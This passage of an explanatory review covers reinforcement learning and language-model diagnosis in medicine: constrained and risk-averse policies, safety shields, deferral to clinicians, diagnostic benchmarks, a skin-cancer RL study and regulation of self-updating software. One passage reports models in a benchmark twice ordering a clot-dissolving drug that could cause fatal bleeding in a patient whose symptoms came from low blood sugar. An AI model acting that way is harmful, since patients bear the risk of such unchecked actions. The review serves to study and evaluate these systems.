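Constrained RL missed 165 of the 201 referrals and ordinary RL missed 168, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues capped the weight on safety costs to keep training stable, so the method could not enforce the limit. The constrained model was right in 51% of cases, while treating every patient locally would be right in 59%. Of the 16 models not trained for the task, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than that, at 60%, and it missed 77% of the referrals.

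The benchmark also included DoctorAgent-RL, which had trained in a simple simulator that covered only asking questions and diagnosing. Its skills did not carry over to the benchmark task, which had more choices. It chose correctly between treatment and referral in 16% of cases and spent 37% of its turns repeating questions.

Constraints looked more effective in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), an offline study of sepsis treatment. A limit on breaches of treatment guidelines cut the policy's breach rate from 13.1% to 5.3%, below the clinicians' 7.9%, and lowered its estimated value only from 0.679 to 0.662. But that estimate comes from fitted Q-evaluation, which badly overrated policies trained on blocks of time in the simulated insulin trial by Frost and colleagues.

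### Planning for the worst cases

A risk-averse objective such as CVaR, which Qin and colleagues used for their Alzheimer's monitoring policy, is calculated from the worst fraction of cases instead of all of them. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to apply a cost limit to CVaR. In the example above, the worst 1% of patients have an average cost of 1 under policy A and 10 under policy B, because a tenth of them die under B. Limiting this average to 1 would allow A and rule out B.

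Guarding against the worst outcomes can reduce average performance only slightly. *Risk-Averse Antibiotics Time Machine Problem* (2025) compares two plans for choosing a sequence of antibiotics. The plan with the best average scored 0.55 overall but 0.00 in the worst tenth of outcomes. The risk-averse plan scored 0.52 overall and 0.31 in the worst tenth.

Learning such a policy takes more data. According to *Return Capping* (2025), common methods discard every episode outside the worst fraction, so training on the worst tenth wastes 90% of the episodes. If dangerous cases make up 1% of patients, about 37% of batches of 100 will contain none. Concentrating on failures also can't produce a successful attempt if the policy never selects the vital question.

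### Rules that block actions

Some actions should be impossible whatever their estimated value. A rule can, for example, prevent the policy from sending a patient with chest pain home before an electrocardiogram. Zhao argues against expressing such prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because the policy can learn to accept the penalty in exchange for other rewards. Rules can also help the policy learn. If a rule makes it ask the vital question in every case, the question contributes to a correct outcome in up to one episode in 100 instead of one in 10,000, though all the other patients have to answer it too.

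A rule works only if the system has the information the rule needs. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used six rules for policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. Two, including the one for drug allergies, never operated because the stroke registry lacked the data. Another rule blocked anticoagulants after bleeding in the brain, but the records did not distinguish tiny spots of blood from a large haemorrhage.

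Fixed rules can also work badly together. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated diabetes patients who received advice on insulin and meals. One set of rules often made glucose control worse than no rules. A large insulin correction pushed glucose too low, the rules then required food, and glucose rose too high again.

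One study mainly tested whether safety carries over to new patients. The researchers trained policies with eight constrained RL methods, using a single patient for each age group and type of diabetes, and then tested them on other patients. With seven of the methods, the new patients spent 8 to 13 percentage points less time in the healthy glucose range than the training patients. The eighth method did badly on both groups. Training on one patient makes this a severe test, but a policy trained at one hospital could have the same problem at another whose patients are older or sicker.

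A more flexible safeguard, the predictive shield, worked better. It forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each likely action and makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 4.4 mmol/L, which leaves a margin above the clinical limit of 3.9. The shield raised time in range by up to 14 points. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast exceeds actual glucose by more than this margin at most 1% of the time, an action that passes the check has at most a 1% chance of causing low glucose. That guarantee covers only one decision. Over 100 decisions with independent 1% risks, the chance of at least one low is 63%. The shield in the experiments also did not block actions that failed the check, but only made them less likely.

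### Handing the case to a clinician

A policy can also have the option of not answering. With the penalties from the earlier testing example, 20 for a missed disease and 5 for a false diagnosis, suppose that a clinician's review costs 1 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability of disease, the policy should hand over the case when

$$\min\big(20p,\;5(1-p)\big)>1$$

which means whenever p is between 5% and 80%. CRS-Triage uses a confidence score instead. The score is lower when vital signs are missing or when the notes and the measurements point to different levels of urgency, and the system defers below a set threshold. Qiang and colleagues also penalise low average confidence in training, since a model could otherwise avoid every mistake by deferring every patient.

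Over a long episode, the timing of a handover also matters, because a clinician who takes over now may be able to prevent a deterioration that will be irreversible in an hour. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) therefore compares the expected results of deferring now and at the next step. On synthetic and real data, this method gave better outcomes for a given number of handovers. It relies on a learned model of how the illness develops, so it may hand over too late if the illness takes an unfamiliar course.

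Deferral helps only if the policy is uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose it misses 10 emergencies among 1,000 patients and defers 200 of the patients to clinicians. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the clinicians will see only about two of the 10. Kimi K2.6's results on GPAgentBench-2K show how poorly the two can match, since the model referred most of the patients who didn't need referral and still missed 40% of those who did.

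### False and misleading answers

False information can make a wrong diagnosis look certain, so a confidence threshold may not catch it. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five language models on 85 cases in which a simulated patient was cooperative or difficult in various ways. The patients kept to their script throughout, unlike ResidencyRL's adversarial patients, who eventually told the truth. The errors also appeared during testing, whereas Muyama and colleagues added noise only to the training data.

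| Patient's behaviour | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% |
| Incoherent | 81.2% |
| Withholds information | 68.9% |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5% |
| Invents some symptoms and denies others | 37.4% |

Incoherent patients did not lower the models' accuracy, because their long answers contained the facts the models needed. Models that asked more questions recovered more of what patients withheld, but asking more did not correct invented symptoms. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model with cooperative patients, but its accuracy fell the most when patients invented symptoms, from 90.6% to 60.0%.

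Some of these wrong diagnoses would be reasonable in a clinic. In one case, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo falsely reports slurred speech and blurred vision, which suggest a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A doctor should investigate these symptoms urgently, but the benchmark would count the resulting diagnosis as wrong. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show how often false answers led a model to miss an emergency.

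True information can also mislead. Dent added ten tasks to HealthCraft in which the safe choice is to withhold a treatment that seems to fit. In one, a patient cannot speak normally because of low blood sugar, which can look like a stroke. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each tried the task three times, and in two of the six attempts the model ordered a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding. A rule that blocks the drug until someone has measured and corrected the patient's blood sugar would prevent this mistake.

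## Comparisons with clinicians and studies with patients

Doctors have used advice from the skin-cancer RL model with unequal penalties in an experiment, though only on stored images. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) began with a supervised classifier trained on 10,015 labelled, magnified images of skin lesions. The classifier gives a probability to each of seven diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition and four harmless ones, including ordinary moles. Training gave extra weight to rare diagnoses but not to dangerous ones. On 1,511 new images, the classifier recognised only 61.4% of the melanomas.

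### A table of penalties for skin lesions

Three dermatologists then agreed on a reward table with a row for each true diagnosis, a column for each possible answer, and a reward or penalty in each cell. Melanoma is the deadliest skin cancer, so missing it should carry a larger penalty than missing another cancer.

A DQN learned to choose the diagnosis with the highest expected reward. Its state combines the classifier's seven probabilities and image features, and its actions are the seven possible diagnoses. It was trained on the same labelled images as the classifier, so the study addresses the consequences of mistakes rather than reducing the number of labels needed.

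| | Classifier | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 79.6% | 87.1% |
| Average accuracy across diagnoses | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Share of all images correct | 80.3% | 78.0% |

The last row follows from the number of errors, which rose from 298 to 333. RL found 31 more of the 171 melanomas and 7 more of the 93 basal cell carcinomas, so it must have made about 73 more mistakes on the other 1,247 lesions. Many of these were presumably false alarms, which can lead to needless surgery. About two extra mistakes for each extra cancer found may well be worthwhile, but the ratio would be higher in a clinic where cancers are rarer than in this test set.

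Barata and colleagues also report that RL made the model less overconfident. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the seven probabilities, which can be at most 2.8 bits. The median entropy rose from 1.13 to 1.81 bits among wrong answers, but it rose more among all answers, from 0.30 to 1.46 bits. This narrowed the gap between the two medians, so by this rough measure the model's uncertainty became a poorer guide to which answers a doctor should check.

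### The same table without RL

Researchers could also apply the reward table to the classifier directly, just as the earlier alarm rule applied two costs to a risk score. If P(k | x) is the probability of diagnosis k for image x, and R(k, a) is the reward for answering a when k is true, the best answer is

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,R(k,a)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a lesion a 20% chance of being a melanoma and an 80% chance of being a mole. The penalty is 10 for missing a melanoma, 2 for calling a mole a melanoma, and 0 for a correct answer. Answering "mole" has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and answering "melanoma" has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The system should therefore answer "melanoma", even though a mole is four times as likely. Choosing answers this way takes no further training, and a hospital could change the penalties in a minute. But it needs accurate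 probabilities, which an overconfident classifier doesn't provide. The DQN might do better because it also receives the image features and can learn where the classifier tends to be wrong.

Barata and colleagues tested something close to this calculation. Ten experts gave the probability of cancer above which they would cut out a lesion, and the researchers applied these thresholds to the classifier. When the only choices were to remove a lesion or dismiss it, the thresholds caught 88.9% of malignant and precancerous lesions, compared with 88.0% for RL and 78.2% for the classifier alone. For melanoma, the thresholds caught 85.4% and RL caught 82.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers added local treatment as an option, the thresholds did clearly better. They led to the wrong treatment for 5.2% of 307 malignant and precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4% for RL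 and 21.8% for the classifier alone.

RL performed best only in the third and hardest test, which involved 524 high-risk patients with 7,375 lesions. Only 55 of the lesions were melanomas, all at an early stage. The system could dismiss, monitor or remove each lesion, and each episode covered all of one patient's lesions.

| Method | Melanomas removed, of 55 | Patients losing more than three harmless lesions |
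|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| RL | 34 | 23 |

The RL model would also have monitored 11 of the remaining melanomas and dismissed 10. But it would have monitored 3,045 harmless lesions as well, nearly six per patient. Barata and colleagues say this matches how expert clinicians follow such patients.

The comparison favours RL in two ways, however. The researchers trained this version of the RL system on other patients from the same collection, while the classifier behind the thresholds had learned from a different set of images. They also adjusted the RL system's input to show how each lesion differs from the patient's others. If a person has forty odd-looking moles, they are probably all harmless, but applying a threshold to one lesion at a time doesn't use that information. Testing a supervised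 model with the same training patients and input would show whether RL contributed anything beyond these two advantages. Barata and colleagues write that RL is not necessarily the best solution, partly because changing the rewards means retraining the model.

### Dermatologists with and without advice

To see whether the model helped doctors, the researchers recruited 89 dermatologists online. Each diagnosed images in batches of ten, first alone and then with the probabilities from either the classifier or the RL model. They also chose what to do about each lesion.

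| | Alone | With the classifier | With the RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management decision | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Melanomas the doctor would remove | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

Some of the dermatologists' improvement over working alone may come from looking at the image a second time. That can't explain the difference between the last two columns, because they took a second look in both. The RL model's advice was better for melanoma, and the dermatologists acted on it.

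Every batch contained two melanomas and two other malignant or precancerous lesions, so 40% of the images needed treatment, and a model that tends to predict melanoma would be right fairly often. In the group of high-risk patients, fewer than 1% of lesions were melanomas, and the same advice would lead to many more unnecessary operations for each cancer found. The study also did not test how dermatologists performed when they saw the classifier's output with the experts' thresholds applied. It shows that advice that gives more weight to avoiding dangerous errors helps doctors find melanomas, but the weighting may not have to come from RL.

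### A test in which doctors and models must ask

The dermatologists saw everything the model saw, but in most of medicine, part of the skill is deciding what to find out. Microsoft researchers built a benchmark for this skill called SDBench. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, first described it. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026.

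The main part of SDBench uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. Three programs run the test:

- The gatekeeper is a language model with the full case file. It reveals a finding only in response to a specific question or order, and refuses vague requests.
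- The judge is another language model, which compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's care would be largely the same.
- The cost estimator adds $300 for each visit to a doctor and looks up each test in the price list of a large US health system. Consecutive questions count as one visit.

At first, the gatekeeper answered "not available" when the case file had no result for a test. Doctors and models could take this as a hint that they were on the wrong track, so the gatekeeper now makes up a result that fits the case. However, it has access to the diagnosis when it does this, as Qiu and colleagues' simulator did. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses questioned eight and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 final diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on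 five, usually because the judge had been too strict.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that makes one existing language model play five doctors, with no RL training for this task. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of three possible diseases, the second picks the tests that best separate them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The five then agree on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

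In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a laboratory test and spent $795 in total. The third doctor's job is essentially to prevent premature closure, which several of the RL systems described earlier were designed to prevent through the reward.

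### Why the doctors' score changed

In the preprint, 21 doctors from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and could not use search engines, books or language models. Nori and colleagues imposed this rule because the published answers are online, but doctors use such resources every day.

The *Science* study added doctors who could look things up. According to EconoTimes, in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 22% without references, which is close to the preprint's figure, and 36% with textbooks and online sources. MAI-DxO scored 83%. The study also had a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The project's website, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, lists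 MIMIC as the source of its second group of real cases. DoNews, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, puts the number of emergency cases at 325 and gives the costs per case for the difficult set:

| Difficult published cases | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
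| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

In these figures, only the version of the system with a budget cost less than human doctors. The standard version cost about $700 more per case than doctors who could use references. Reuters, however, reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that diagnosis cost less with the system than with human doctors.

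The comparison left out specialists and teams of doctors, who would normally handle such cases. A general practitioner who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but SDBench would count that sensible referral as a failure to diagnose. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and add that none of the journal's cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint. A system could therefore score well by always suspecting something rare, and its score would not measure how many healthy people it would send for a biopsy.

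The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary medicine, and the doctors scored higher on them, but a 33-point gap remains. This gap was measured in a text-based exercise, where the doctors had to think of a question for every finding. Doctors in an emergency department can see that a patient is pale and short of breath.

### How much the underlying model contributed

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors came from the language model. On the difficult cases, GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than the doctors who had references, and the panel added 4 more. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian article on the study, that the panel made little difference to accuracy or cost on the emergency cases.

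The panel's effect varied a good deal between models. It raised accuracy on the difficult cases from 72% to nearly 87% with GPT-5.5 and from 46.4% to almost 69% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed at about 85%. Without the panel, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5, so results from a short prompt can greatly understate a model's ability.

If better instructions can add 15 points without any training, an RL-trained model should have to beat a carefully prompted version of the model it started from to show that RL helped. Physicians rated ResidencyRL in a comparison of this kind, but many other studies compare RL only with a plainly prompted model.

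Models may also score highly because they have memorised the cases. To test for this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the others. Models released in 2026 may have seen some of these cases, so each new generation of models needs to be tested on newer ones.

In an earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on real emergency records from patients the hospital had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, as Michigan Public reported in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). According to Semafor, in *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model was right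 or nearly right in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%. Because hospital staff had already decided what to ask, measure and write down, the study tests how well a model interprets information, which language models do better than gathering it. epocrates, in *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, advises using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively, on new patients as they arrive.

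### From replay to trial

Zhao arranges the evidence for healthcare RL as a ladder with six rungs. Evidence on a higher rung depends on evidence from the lower rungs and does not replace it. The last column of the table below shows where some of the work from earlier sections falls on the ladder.

| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Doctors can check when the prenatal ultrasound tool would stop |
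| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | The Paris records contain no negative sickle cell tests |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem better than current care? | Replays of blood-test policies on MIMIC |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Insulin policies tested on new simulated patients |
| Prospective study | Does it help in a working clinic? | DoctorAgent-RL's 20 patients are a small first step |
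| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | REFUEL's developers report hospital use but no results from it |

The ladder helps readers avoid treating a good score on one rung as evidence for another. Even a sophisticated off-policy estimate belongs on the third rung, and it can't show whether nurses would notice an alarm or doctors would follow the advice. Zhao finds that the field has many policies but little evidence about their use, and that research on acute care usually relies on one or two intensive-care databases.

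The move to real patients can happen in steps. After a replay, the developers of a sepsis monitor, for example, would test it on records from another hospital. They would then run it on live data without showing staff the warnings. This reveals practical faults that are missing from a cleaned-up database, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours after the time on its label. Next, staff on a few wards would see the warnings but be free to ignore them. Finally, a controlled trial would compare patients whose staff had the warnings with patients whose staff did not.

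A silent run still can't show what happens once people act on the policy. Zhao points out that a new policy changes which patient states occur. If early warnings lead to early antibiotics, many of the monitored patients will be partly treated. Such patients were rare in the training data, so the monitor may become less accurate.

The last step requires a large trial. Suppose 10% of patients die under current care and the warnings would reduce this to 8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 3,200 patients in each group. It needs more if the researchers assign whole wards to each group rather than individual patients, which they may have to do because what a nurse learns from one patient's warnings can affect how she cares for others.

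Zhao argues that a policy should need more evidence the more immediate and irreversible the actions it is allowed to take. A program that controls an insulin pump would need much more evidence than one that suggests another question to a doctor.

### Studies with patients

The most advanced study of diagnostic conversations with patients examined AMIE, Google's consultation system, and appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. DoNews describes it as a feasibility study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which 98 patients completed both an online conversation with AMIE and a clinic visit. Each patient first typed answers to AMIE's questions from home while a doctor watched live. Before the clinic visit, the doctor could read the conversation or a summary of it.

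A feasibility study tests whether the procedure works at all, and 98 patients are enough for that but too few to establish safety. Even if no patient in a group of 98 were harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3%. The live supervision was a sensible precaution, but it means the study tested AMIE together with a doctor who could step in.

Accuracy is also hard to measure because a doctor who has read AMIE's conversation with the patient is no longer an independent check on it. If AMIE never asked about recent travel and the doctor relied on the summary, both could miss malaria, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that AMIE was right. Patients may also change their story when they repeat it to the doctor. The study tested the whole system, so it doesn't separately measure what RL training adds.

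In Microsoft's planned study, also at Beth Israel Deaconess, MAI-DxO and doctors will assess patients separately. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, according to Сизов. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study will cover emergency and urgent care, and Dominic King of Microsoft AI expects it to be the largest of its kind. Microsoft gave no start date, EconoTimes reports.

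This design is close to the silent run in the sepsis example. It should show how often MAI-DxO is right about ordinary patients, including those with nothing seriously wrong, whom the difficult journal cases left out. It won't show whether using the system helps patients, because their treatment stays the same. Where the system and the doctor disagree, researchers will need later evidence, such as test results or a return visit, to tell which was right.

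The evidence from patients is thinner for RL itself. It includes DoctorAgent-RL's 20 patients, who had no comparison group, and the few trials in Frost and colleagues' review. Randomised experiments are more common in mobile health, where Zhao describes programs that decide when to send phone users suggestions to be more active. Researchers can randomise each message because a badly timed one does little harm, whereas randomly withholding warnings of a possible heart attack could do serious harm. They also see the response within hours. But they usually measure short-term changes in behaviour, so even these experiments seldom show that anyone's health improved.

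### Over-reliance and alarm fatigue

A policy that gives advice acts only through the people who receive it, so Zhao treats the clinician and the system as one joint policy. Zhao warns that this joint policy can do harm in two ways even when the model is accurate. Clinicians may trust the machine's answer over other evidence (automation bias), or they may stop responding after too many warnings (alert fatigue, also called alarm fatigue).

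Suppose a doctor would recognise 80 of 100 emergencies and a model would flag 90, and their errors are independent. If the doctor examines everyone and also acts on the model's flags, together they miss 2. If she accepts the model's answer, they miss 10. If she examines only the patients the model flags and relies on her own judgement about them, they find 90 × 0.8 = 72 and miss 28, compared with the 20 she would miss alone. A model with the same accuracy can therefore help or harm, depending on how the doctor uses it.

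In the skin-cancer study, dermatologists advised by the RL model recognised 83.9% of melanomas, while the model had recognised 79.5% on the full test set. This gives some reassurance, as the dermatologists seem to have added something to the model's answers. But these averages don't show how often dermatologists changed a correct diagnosis to match a wrong suggestion. The participants also knew they were taking part in an online test, and a tired doctor at the end of a shift may check the model's suggestions less carefully.

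Alarm fatigue changes which monitor is best. The monitor described earlier caught 9 of 10 deteriorations in 1,000 patient-hours and raised 99 false alarms. If staff who hear so many false alarms respond to only half of all alarms, they act on 4.5 deteriorations on average. A quieter monitor with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99% raises 7 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. If staff respond to 90% of its alarms, they act on 6.3 deteriorations on average. The less sensitive monitor therefore protects more patients, but a replay that assumes staff answer every alarm would rank the more sensitive one higher.

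RL could have an advantage over a simple threshold when false alarms affect how staff respond to later ones. On a real ward, unlike in a replay, a false alarm at 2 p.m. makes a nurse less likely to come at 4 p.m. RL is designed to account for such delayed effects, so a policy could learn to hold back a doubtful warning to keep the staff's attention for a better one. It would need data on how staff respond to alarms, which old records from a ward without the monitor don't contain. Simulating nurses would raise the same doubts as simulating patients.

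A trial should therefore measure more than the model's accuracy. Zhao recommends recording how the system presented its advice, how quickly staff responded and when they overrode it. Trials could also check whether the advice changes what doctors write down. If a doctor accepts a suggested diagnosis and enters it in the record, the next version of the model may train on that entry as though an independent expert had supplied it. The hospital would then appear to be collecting thousands of labels without extra work, but many would just repeat the model's own answers.

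### Rules for software that keeps learning

An RL system could in principle keep learning after release, adjusting its policy with every patient. US and EU law allow medical software to change, but the manufacturer must either describe the changes in advance or have the changed software assessed again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals, if the professionals can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from a monitor, or that advises patients directly. The skin-cancer model and most bedside alarms would therefore count as devices.

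Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. A plan might allow monthly retraining on new patients if each version passes a fixed test. That plan would not cover a policy that began ordering a new kind of test on its own.

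The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 normally requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for such devices. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Developers must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs, and the people who oversee the system must be able to recognise automation bias. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally set them to begin in August 2027, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

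Such tests become less reliable when a system is updated often. Suppose each new version must catch at least 190 of 200 emergencies to pass. A faulty version that really catches only 90% of emergencies has a 0.8% chance of passing by luck. If the developers produce a version that bad every week for a year and test each one on fresh cases, there is a 34% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same 200 cases saves labels, but developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes will gradually fit it to those cases. A system that keeps learning therefore needs a steady supply of newly labelled patients, even if it needed few labels to begin with.
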